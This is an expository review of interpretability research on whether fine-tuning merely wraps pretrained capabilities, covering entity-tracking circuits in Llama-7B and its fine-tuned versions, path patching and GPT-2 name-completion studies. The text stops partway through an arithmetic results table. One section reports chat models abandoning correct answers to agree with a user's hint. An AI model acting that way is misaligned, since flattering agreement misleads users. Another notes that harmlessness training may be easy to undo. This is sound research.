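# Does a Strong Pretrained Capability Make Fine-Tuning a Thin Wrapper?

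## What it means for fine-tuning to add a wrapper

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has a wide range of skills and facts, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. They also use a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the network smaller. This rate is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average, according to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023),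 in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*.

A base model can often already do something close to what fine-tuning is meant to teach it. Fine-tuning might then leave that ability intact and add a small adjustment on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. If a developer trains a model to stop writing insults and the training adds only a wrapper, the model keeps the ability to write them, and later training on an unrelated task may expose it again. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on several studies, and suggest that harmlessness training may be easy to undo. Whether fine-tuning adds only a wrapper also affects how far research on a base model applies to the chatbots and specialist models that companies build from it.

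### Layers, heads and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of similar layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer as a set of parallel streams, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Each stream works like a memory that the components of every layer read from and write to.

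The main components of a layer are attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head at the last word can fetch information from the position of "France". Researchers often associate heads with skills such as copying a pattern, and MLPs with stored facts, though the division is rough.

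One head rarely does a whole task. Researchers use "circuit" to mean the subset of components that carries out a task, along with the connections between them. From here on, "capability" means a task whose answer the model can compute on a stated range of inputs, whether or not it gives that answer by default.

Fine-tuning need not change many weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze the pretrained weights and train small extra matrices beside them. For example, a weight matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, one for every 256 in W₀. These sizes follow an example in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported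 a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Whether fine-tuning adds a wrapper depends on how it changes the model's computation, not on how many weights training may touch. A LoRA update is small and leaves the old weights as they were, but it adds matrices to every layer, so it can alter any step of a computation and could in principle give the model a new mechanism. Training that updates every weight can still produce a wrapper, as it often did in the small models that Jain and colleagues studied.

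### Three things fine-tuning might do

A wrapper is a small, localised change that transforms the output of a capability and leaves the capability intact. For example, if a kitchen scale shows grams, the manufacturer can make it show ounces by adding a chip that divides the reading by 28.35 before it reaches the display. The scale weighs exactly as it did before, and removing the chip restores the reading in grams.

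Now suppose the scale's readings wobble because its sensor's signal is faint. The manufacturer boosts the signal, and the readings settle. The scale still finds the weight in the same way. In amplification, fine-tuning likewise makes an existing mechanism work better, or brings it into use more often, without changing what it computes.

Neither repair helps a cook who wants to know the temperature of the soup, because nothing in the scale responds to heat. The scale would need a built-in thermometer. In a language model, the equivalent is a new mechanism, a computation that the fine-tuned model uses and the base model did not have.

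Jain and colleagues drew up a slightly different list, with deletion in place of the new mechanism. Deletion is about what happens to the old capability, and a new mechanism is about where the new behaviour comes from, so fine-tuning can do either one or both. Results from real models are also mixed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared a base model with its fine-tuned versions and found that the same circuit was mainly responsible for the behaviour in all of them, but that two of the fine-tuned models also used additional heads.

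### Tools for telling them apart

Researchers have to examine the network's internals and intervene on them to tell whether fine-tuning wrapped an existing ability or built a new one. Test scores cannot distinguish the two, because both can produce the same answers.

Pruning means deleting chosen weights or neurons and checking what the model can still do. If deleting a few neurons brings back the old behaviour, those neurons were probably the wrapper.

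A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a review is favourable. Probes detect only correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then checking those by other means.

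Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", runs it again on "The capital of Italy is", and then repeats the French run with one component's activation copied from the Italian run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component helps to carry information about which country the prompt names.

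Circuit discovery repeats this kind of intervention across the whole network and keeps the components and connections that matter for a task. Researchers then disable everything else and measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone. The result depends on whether they set the disabled activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on some other input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this work, points out that this choice can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Sharkey and colleagues note that a faithful circuit may also fit the average example well but individual examples poorly.

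Chat models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly often switch to a wrong option once the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used patching to locate the attention heads behind these switches. In three models, resetting the eight most influential heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across four kinds of hint, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text, although a common explanation is that models learn to switch during fine-tuning because human raters reward agreement.

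They then fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. Its rate of switching in chat format rose to at least that of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and resetting eight heads they had identified in Meta's own chat version undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Two hundred examples on other subjects are very unlikely to have built a hint-following mechanism from nothing. More likely, the tuning amplified an existing mechanism, bringing it into use in a new format. The finding is limited to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers. In one larger model, the effect was spread over more heads.

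### The hypothesis and what would test it

Cases like this one suggest a general rule for comparing many tasks with the same base model and fine-tuning method. The stronger and more accessible the base model's existing capability for a task, the more of the fine-tuned model's performance on that task will come from computations the base model already contained, whether wrapped or amplified, and the less will come from a new mechanism.

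Part of the rule that a strong pretrained capability makes fine-tuning a thin wrapper nearly follows from how training works. Training corrects a model according to its errors, so the weights hardly move where the base model already gives the right answer with confidence. The rule is interesting only as a claim about the kind of change fine-tuning makes, especially on tasks where it brings a real gain.

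Testing whether a strong pretrained capability makes fine-tuning a thin wrapper requires tasks, or versions of a model, in which the capability differs in strength. Someone who studies a single task that the base model does well may find the old mechanism intact, but has nothing to compare it with. Strength also has to be measured before fine-tuning, because calling a capability strong on the grounds that fine-tuning left it alone assumes the conclusion. Possible measures, such as accuracy or the probability that the model gives to the right answer, may disagree, and the format of the questions matters too. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues examined could barely answer correctly in chat format, so testing them only in that format would have underestimated them. Finally, the test needs a measure of what changed inside the network that does not depend on its scores, such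 as the share of the fine-tuned model's performance that the base model's circuit can reproduce.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, come close to this design. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, on tasks that included arithmetic, judging sentiment and choosing a gendered pronoun, and extracted the circuit repeatedly during training. For each connection e in the network, they measured I(e), the effect of patching e on the output. Their Circuit Distance is the sum, over all connections, of |I(e) before − I(e) after|, scaled so that tasks are comparable. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had mastered at the start than on tasks it had not, which is the direction the hypothesis predicts.

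On the pronoun task, the base model began above 85% accuracy, yet fine-tuning still replaced many of the critical components. Circuits also changed substantially in runs that began at 100%. These changes don't establish that fine-tuning replaced the original mechanism, because Circuit Distance measures which connections matter and by how much, not what they compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats circuits built from whole components as non-unique, meaning that researchers can find more than one for the same behaviour. A different set of heads may therefore be performing the old computation. Chen and colleagues' results support the hypothesis about the amount of change but leave the kind of change open.

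Some developers use base-model research to locate the components behind a skill, then train only those. The same experiments weaken the case for this practice. When Chen and colleagues trained 800 components chosen for their role in arithmetic, the model did hardly better than one in which they trained 800 components picked at random. Choosing components by their role helped only when they enlarged the circuit. This seems at odds with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the heads they studied stayed relevant from one version of a model to another. The difference may come from the training. Chen and colleagues trained on the target task itself for ten passes through the data, with a second task alongside, whereas the 200 assistant examples were unrelated to hints.

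### Strength is not relevance

A model may solve a fine-tuning task with a capability that wasn't meant for it. Suppose the cook now wants the scale to measure volume, and every example the manufacturer tries is a cup of water. A gram of water fills one millilitre, so a chip that relabels grams as millilitres gets every example right. But it reports 100 millilitres of honey as about 140, because the scale, though excellent at weighing, has no way of measuring volume.

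Jain and colleagues call a capability weakly relevant when it solves the task only on the fine-tuning data, as weighing does here, and strongly relevant when it solves the task in general, as weighing does for a cook who wants ounces. Relevance is a relation between a capability and a task, so it is different from pretraining strength, which is how well and how accessibly the base model has a capability. If the base model is poor at the target task but has a shortcut, a wrapper is likely. If it is poor at the task and has no shortcut, fine-tuning has to build something new or fail. If it is good at the task and also has a shortcut, fine-tuning could rely on either.

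A study that finds a wrapper must establish which capability lies underneath it before its result can count for or against the hypothesis. This is hard in a large commercial model because nobody has a full list of its capabilities. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models to count how often a given letter appears in a string. They could then separately control how often pretraining asked for the letter that fine-tuning would later ask for, and how often a shortcut gave the right answer in the fine-tuning data.

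## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Jain and colleagues knew what their counting models could do, but researchers studying a model pretrained on ordinary text must find the mechanism behind a skill before they can check what fine-tuning does to it. Prakash and colleagues did this for entity tracking, which means keeping track of which thing in a text has which property. They found the circuit responsible in a base model, ran the same circuit in three fine-tuned versions, and concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally altering it. Their measurements support a good part of that conclusion, but they also show that more than half of the improvement lies outside the original circuit.

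### Seven boxes and four models

Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them. A version with three boxes would be "The spoon is in Box K, the candle is in Box T, the map is in Box B. Box T contains the", and the correct next word is "candle". The box letters are random, and no object moves between boxes. Choosing one of the seven objects at random would give 14% accuracy.

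Prakash and colleagues took the task from a dataset by Kim and Schuster but changed the word order to put the object first. In the original, the description has the same wording as the question ("Box T contains the candle"), so a model can answer by finding the matching text and copying the next word. The new order prevents this.

The base model is Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations people shared on the website ShareGPT. Goat-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on synthetic arithmetic problems. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data without LoRA, so all of its weights could change.

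On 500 prompts, Llama-7B was right 66% of the time and Vicuna-7B 67%, while both models fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. The arithmetic data had no boxes in it, so the gain is a side effect. A preserved mechanism is therefore less surprising than it would be after training on the boxes themselves, because the training never corrected the model's answers about boxes and so put little direct pressure on the weights to produce them differently.

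### How path patching finds the circuit

In ordinary activation patching, a researcher replaces a head's output for every later component that reads it. If the answer changes, the head may have affected it directly or through other heads in later layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate these routes. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver, replaces only what the sender passes directly to the receiver, and lets the rest of the network respond. They used it to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

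Prakash and colleagues applied the method to 300 box prompts. They paired each prompt with a noise prompt that had a different question, different letters and different objects, and scored each path by

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right object. If that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when a head's message comes from the noise prompt, the score is −0.25. The paths with the most negative scores went into the circuit.

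Prakash and colleagues searched backwards from the answer. With the model's output as the receiver, they found heads at the last word of the prompt that attend mainly to the right object. An attention head forms a query at its own position, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and copies a value from the positions whose keys match best. To learn why the heads attend to the right object, the researchers made the heads' queries the new receiver, which led to another group of heads at the last word. They then patched the values that this second group copies and found heads at the box letter in the question. Patching the values that those heads copy led to heads at the same letter in the description.

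| Group | Name | Where it acts | Heads before pruning | Heads after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value Fetchers | Last word of the prompt | 50 | 40 |
| B | Position Transmitters | Last word of the prompt | 10 | 7 |
| C | Position Detectors | Box letter in the question | 25 | 20 |
| D | Structure Readers | Same letter in the description | 5 | 5 |

Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cut-off, so the researchers chose the group sizes, 90 heads in all, and then pruned. Removing one head from a group of similar heads often changes nothing, because the others cover for it. They therefore tested each head v after removing a set K as well, containing up to 30% of the other heads in its group, and computed

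[F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)] / F(C without K and v),

where C is the circuit and F is its accuracy. Heads that scored below 1% dropped out, which left 72. This count includes a head once for each place where it acts, so head 23 of layer 11 appears in three of the four groups. The whole model has 1,024 heads.

To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and left the MLPs on. Wang and colleagues prefer the average to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average. The circuit scored 0.66, the same as the whole model, so its faithfulness was 1.00. Random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero.

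### One question, step by step

Suppose the question is about Box T, and the description says that the candle is in Box T.

1. At the letter T in the description, Structure Readers in layers 8 to 12 attend to the words of that clause ("the candle is in Box T") and collect information about it.
2. At the letter T in the question, Position Detectors in layers 1 to 13 attend back to the T in the description and copy what they find there.
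3. At the last word, "the", Position Transmitters in layers 11 to 19 attend to the T in the question and bring the information forward.
4. Also at the last word, Value Fetchers in layers 14 to 29 use that information as their query. It directs them to "candle", and they raise the probability of that word.

One sentence in the paper lists the names of the two middle groups in the reverse of the order used here. The names here match the paper's appendix and Prakash and colleagues' conference slides, and they also fit the direction in which the information travels.

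The names come from a test of what each group of heads passes on. In one example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. The test copies a head's output from the alternate run into the original run. If the head carries the object itself, the answer should become "computer". If it carries the object's position, the answer should become "cross", because the computer is third in the alternate prompt and the cross is third in the original. "Cross" is not the original answer and does not appear in the alternate prompt, so that result would be hard to explain another way. The test for a head that carries the letter uses an alternate prompt that asks about Box Y, which should change the answer to "pot", the object in Box Y in the original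 prompt.

The researchers trained a mask over each group instead of testing heads one by one. Training selected which heads to patch to make the target word as likely as possible, with a small penalty for each head patched. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried its position. The Structure Readers responded to none of the three tests, and their name describes only where they attend.

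A separate experiment supports the same route. The researchers stopped the last word from attending to chosen earlier words, then lifted the block one layer at a time. Accuracy depended on attention to the box letter in the question at earlier layers and to the object itself at later layers. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen word did not reduce accuracy.

How the model represents position is less clear. Transplanting positional information worked about equally well when the alternate prompt had filler text before the descriptions (a success rate of 0.35), after them (0.34) or between an object and its box (0.38). Adding a clause about a box at the start lowered the rate to 0.25, and changing "is in" to "is not in" for the box in question lowered it to 0.18. The researchers guess that the model counts object-box pairings from the beginning of the text and also encodes the kind of each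 pairing.

### The base circuit inside the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, without adding, dropping or adjusting any.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
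| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The heads also kept the same functions after fine-tuning. The same patching tests showed that the Value Fetchers still carried information about objects, and the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters still carried information about positions. The Value Fetchers performed better in all three fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B, by as much as 20% in Goat.

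This is good evidence that arithmetic training did not replace the old mechanism with an unrelated one. If it had, it would be odd for these 72 heads to reach 0.72 or 0.73 when random sets of the same size reach 0.01. The circuit also still worked in FLoat, whose training could have changed any weight.

Vicuna hardly improved, so it adds little to the case for enhancement. It does show that the circuit remains after training on conversations, but this is a weaker finding than the others.

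### How much of the gain the old circuit explains

The base circuit's faithfulness of 0.89 in Goat mostly reflects accuracy that the base model already had. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, from 0.66 to 0.82. The base circuit alone reaches 0.73 in Goat, which accounts for 7 of those points, and the other 9 depend on heads outside it. In FLoat the split is 6 and 10. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between 7 and 9 is too small to mean much, but a substantial part of the gain clearly needs heads outside the base circuit. Some of the 7 points may also come from changes in Goat's MLPs, which were running too.

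Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They describe both as roughly supersets of the Llama-7B circuit, but the overlap is a little looser than that. Of the 72 heads in the Llama-7B circuit, 54 appear in the same group of the Goat circuit, and 54 in the same group of the FLoat circuit. Most of the missing heads are Value Fetchers, of which 27 out of 40 remain. Of Goat's 175 heads, 121 are not in the base circuit.

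The researchers infer that fine-tuning inserted additional components, but circuit size is weak evidence for this because they chose how many candidate heads each search started with. They used 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for each arithmetic model. Pruning then removed 20% of the candidates in Llama-7B, leaving 72, and about 12% in the other two. Starting with 200 candidates in Llama-7B might also have left well over 72 heads.

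Running each circuit in each of the models makes this possibility more than a quibble.

| Heads switched on | In Llama-7B | In Goat-7B | In FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B's circuit (72) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat-7B's circuit (175) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat-7B's circuit (175) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| All heads | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in Llama-7B, 11 points higher than the full Llama-7B model. These weights have not been fine-tuned, so the heads that Goat uses could already do most of what they do in Goat, and something else in the base model was lowering its score. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the cause is negative heads, which push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small and speculated that they help the model hedge and so avoid large errors.

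If that is right, arithmetic training helped partly by reducing interference, though it's hard to say how much. With Goat's circuit, replacing Llama-7B's weights with Goat's adds only 4 points (0.77 to 0.81), which would mean most of the gain came from reduced interference. With FLoat's circuit, replacing Llama-7B's weights with FLoat's adds 13 points (0.69 to 0.82), which would mean most of it came from improvements inside the circuit. The split depends on which heads the researcher switches on, so the 7 points credited to the base circuit reflect one reasonable choice.

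Better evidence that the arithmetic models use more heads comes from tests of completeness, which Wang and colleagues introduced. If a circuit contains everything that matters, removing a group of heads should hurt the circuit and the whole model equally. When Prakash and colleagues removed the 40 Value Fetchers from the whole of Llama-7B, accuracy fell to 0.19, barely above chance. When they removed all 68 Value Fetchers of the Goat circuit from Goat, accuracy fell only to 0.41, and removing 68 from FLoat left it at 0.51. So more heads could fetch the object after fine-tuning than before, including some outside the 175 in the circuit. Some of these may be backup heads, which work only when the usual ones are missing. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which had not been fine-tuned in this way.

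Prakash and colleagues say that the extra heads implement the same functionality. As groups they do, but the results for individual heads are more mixed. About 70% of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters in Llama-7B's circuit carried position, compared with 18 of 40 Position Detectors and 15 of 28 Position Transmitters in Goat's circuit, and 22 of 40 and 13 of 29 in FLoat's. The mask favours small sets, so the heads it left out may duplicate others rather than do anything unusual. But nobody has identified what those heads contribute, and the claim that they have the same function is an inference from the others in their group.

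Amplification is still the best description of these results. The original heads keep their roles and work better after arithmetic training, and many of the added heads were already useful before it. The experiments found no sign of a new mechanism, though they did not test for one in the MLPs or among the heads whose role remains unknown.

### Where the improvement passes through

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt instead of the usual one model and two prompts. They gave Goat and Llama-7B the same question, recorded the output of a group of heads in Goat, and substituted it for the output of the same heads in Llama-7B. If Llama-7B then answers better, the improvement reaches the answer through those heads. They repeated this with FLoat in place of Goat.

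Llama-7B could use the signals from both models fine-tuned on arithmetic, which suggests that fine-tuning left the internal encoding largely unchanged. This wasn't guaranteed, because two models can encode the same information in different directions or at different scales, and then one couldn't use the other's signals.

Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. Patching the Position Transmitters also raised it well above its usual level. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models represent the right object better and pass on better information about its position.

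Patching the Value Fetchers may help simply because they come last in the circuit, though. Their output in Goat already reflects everything that happened earlier in Goat, so patching them would recover the whole gain whether the improvement was in the Value Fetchers or before them. Patching the Position Transmitters also helps, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came earlier.

Cross-model patching therefore identifies a place that the improvement passes through, but not which weights produced it. The experiment patched the original and added heads of the larger Goat and FLoat circuits together, so it can't separate their effects. Prakash and colleagues speculate that both contributed. A further experiment could patch only the shared Value Fetchers while giving them Llama-7B's own positional information. If this still brought Llama-7B to 0.82, the change would be in those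 heads.

### Does training on mathematics improve entity tracking?

The gain is narrower than it looks. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compares Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on the original task, where each description names the box first and the prompt includes two worked examples. Up to 12 operations move, add or remove objects before the model lists the contents of each box.

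For boxes that at least one operation had changed, Llama-7B scored 4.3% and FLoat 5.9%. Neither beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with that box. For boxes that no operation had changed, Llama-7B scored 97.9% and FLoat 89.3%, so arithmetic training made the model worse at the easy cases. Kim and colleagues note that their scores should not be expected to match those of Prakash and colleagues, because the tasks differ.

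Still, Llama-7B's strength at entity tracking depends heavily on the version of the task. With the original wording and two worked examples, it names the contents of an untouched box almost perfectly. When the wording puts the object first, its accuracy falls to 66%, and once objects start to move, it does no better than guessing. The 16-point gain was measured on one version, in which the base model had some ability and plenty of room to improve.

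Kim and colleagues also compared other pairs of models and found no consistent benefit from training on mathematics across model families. OpenMathMistral, which is Mistral-7B further trained on 1.8 million solutions to maths problems, did slightly better than Mistral-7B only when seven operations had affected a box, and did worse in most other cases. DeepSeek-Math performed about as well as DeepSeek-Coder, the model it was built from. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama further trained on mathematics, scored 47.9% on changed boxes, against 45.5% for Code Llama.

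Further training on code, by contrast, clearly helped the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek's 7B model, with smaller gains in the 7B version of Llama 2 and in Gemma. But the comparison with mathematics isn't fair. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion tokens of code, and OpenMathMistral's dataset is about a hundred times smaller. The two models trained on natural mathematical text had also been trained on code beforehand. Training on a great deal of mathematics might therefore still help, but Goat and FLoat don't show that training on structured data improves entity tracking in general.

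The effects of chat tuning were closer to what one would expect if the strength of the pretrained capability matters. Chat tuning tended to help base models more than models already trained on code, and among the base models it helped the smaller ones most. These gains in scores could come from amplification, a new mechanism or just better handling of the answer format.

### Later circuit studies

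Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, have since looked for the same circuit in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B, using path patching, and found the same four groups of heads. They extracted one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects that a later sentence puts into a box. In CodeLlama-13B, the two circuits shared a fair number of Value Fetchers and Position Transmitters but few heads from the other two groups. When they replaced one circuit's Structure Readers with the other's, though, the circuit kept much of its accuracy, so two different sets of heads were doing the same job.

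This helps the case that Goat's extra heads do work the base model already did, but it also weakens any inference from shared heads to a shared mechanism. Tang and colleagues make both points. Because of this caution, Prakash and colleagues' tests of what the heads carry are stronger evidence than their counts of overlapping heads.

Tang and colleagues also found that when the models are told to remove an object from one box, they treat it as gone from every box. If the prompt says that the hat is in Box 3 and then tells the model to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of cases. Signs of the same shortcut appear in Llama-2-13B, the base model from which Meta made CodeLlama-13B, though not in Llama-2-7B. So the training on code that made Code Llama a better tracker seems to have left a flawed mechanism in place. This conclusion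 is tentative because the evidence from Llama-2-13B comes only from how the model ranks candidate words, but circuit work on the two models could test it.

Position also explains only part of how models track entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. With 20 groups of items in the prompt, position controlled the answer when the question was about the first or last group, but explained only about 20% of answers about the middle groups. There the models relied more on a lexical signal, which finds the answer through the item named in the question, and a reflexive signal, which points directly at the answer word. A model combining all three signals matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that Prakash and colleagues' purely positional account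 had low faithfulness with seven boxes, meaning that position predicted the answers poorly. This does not affect the finding that the 72 heads reproduce the model's accuracy.

A fine-tuned model could keep the same heads but change the balance of signals they carry. The 2024 tests covered the object, the letter and the position, so they might have detected a shift from position to letter, but they did not test for a direct pointer to the answer. If arithmetic training made Goat rely more on such a pointer, the experiments would probably have shown only that the Value Fetchers performed better.

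The basic idea of fetching an answer by an internal reference has held up in much larger models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories about two characters who each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. They found that the model tags characters, objects and contents by order of appearance, and later uses a copy of the tag to look up the answer. When they transplanted the tag from one story into another in the middle layers, the model gave the answer that the transplanted tag pointed to, which was correct for neither story. They report related results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

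Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used the 2024 roles as a guide to study a task in which two boxes swap contents. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads reached 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the whole model. The model appears to leave the original description unchanged and apply the swap only when the question arrives.

These studies make it more likely that circuits like Llama-7B's are common. They provide little evidence about fine-tuning, because none of them traces a circuit in both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

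### One task and one level of strength

Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and that they would need more of both to know whether the result is typical. The study is even more limited as a test of the hypothesis about strength, because all three models derive from Llama-7B, which scored 0.66 on the task, where guessing gives 0.14. Without a weaker or stronger base model for comparison, the study can't show that the mechanism survived because the pretrained capability was strong.

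Researchers could have varied the strength of the pretrained capability within the same models, for example by changing the wording of the task. In Kim and colleagues' results, different wordings take Llama-7B from near-perfect scores to guessing. They could then trace the circuit for each wording before and after arithmetic training, and see whether the old heads account for less of the performance where the base model was worse. This would require training that improves performance on every wording, and the arithmetic training did not improve it on the harder ones.

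The study also doesn't follow the circuit during training, so it doesn't show whether the added heads joined early or late. Later work disputes the conclusion that fine-tuning mostly enhances what is already in the model, based on arithmetic tasks that the base model does badly.

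## Arithmetic tasks that the base model does badly

Prakash and colleagues trained their models on data that had nothing to do with boxes, and found the old mechanism still at work. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, think that choices like this explain why earlier researchers found little more than enhancement. In their view, those researchers either tuned models on general data or picked tasks that the base model already did well, such as indirect object identification, which GPT-2 gets right about 98% of the time. They wanted to know what happens when a model does a task badly and then learns from examples of that same task, which they consider closer to practice. (This is not the group that introduced path patching, although the first author of that study is also called Wang.)

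They trained three models on arithmetic and concluded that fine-tuning keeps most of a circuit's components but changes the connections between them enough to form a new circuit. Together with the earlier results, this appears to be good support for the hypothesis, since fine-tuning seems to enhance strong capabilities and rebuild weak ones, but the studies differ in much more than the strength of the base model. Counting changed connections also has problems.

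### Training GPT-2 on a task it already does well

Indirect object identification is the name-completion task studied in the paper that introduced path patching. In "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the right answer is "Rebecca", the name that appears only once. In GPT-2 small, one set of heads detects at the second "Mark" that the name is repeated. A second set moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third set, the Name Movers, away from "Mark", so that they copy "Rebecca" into the answer. The circuit also has the negative heads (called Negative Name Movers) and backup heads described earlier.

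Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on 6,360 of these sentences for 1 to 100 passes through the data and traced the circuit again at each stage with path patching. They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next word, and a difference of d between two words means the model considers the first e^d times as likely as the second. Before training, the right name's logit was 3.55 higher than the wrong name's, which gives odds of about 35 to 1.

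| Passes through the data | Whole model | Circuit found at that stage | Part due to added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | None |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The last column comes from running GPT-2's original circuit inside the trained model and comparing it with the new circuit. The added heads accounted for about a fifth of the new circuit's score after three passes and less than 2% after 100, by which point the original heads accounted for nearly all of it. This result is clearer than the one for the boxes.

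The original heads improved in ways that fit their old roles. One Name Mover attended much less to the repeated name. A backup head became a regular Name Mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The Negative Name Movers also grew stronger, even after 100 passes, although they work against the right answer. This makes more sense if training strengthened the whole existing circuit than if it built a separate solution.

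Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The Name Movers now promoted the repeated name, and the Negative Name Movers had reversed as well. The model had not gained a separate component that blocked the right answer. When the researchers retrained it on correct sentences, the original mechanism came back. So the training had changed the existing heads without adding a wrapper or creating a new mechanism.

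The same pattern held on a second task, in which GPT-2 has to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Versions of GPT-2 that others had tuned on general data gave similar results. Tuning on instructions, for instance, raised the logit difference for names to 5.39, with a circuit of about the same size.

This is good evidence of amplification, but GPT-2 was already 98% accurate, so training could do little except widen a margin that was already large. After 100 passes, the odds were about 450 billion to 1. An existing mechanism can supply extra confidence without any new computation. Training that takes a model from wrong answers to right ones is a harder test.

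### Five kinds of arithmetic

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The five tasks were adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing a number sequence, finding the least common multiple of two numbers, and evaluating a linear function. They repeated the first task with larger and larger numbers. Each task had between 2,000 and 5,000 questions. They used 80% of these for training and 20% for measuring accuracy and finding circuits.

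| Task | Accuracy before training (%) | After training all weights (%) | After LoRA with rank 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, up to 100 | 46.9 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
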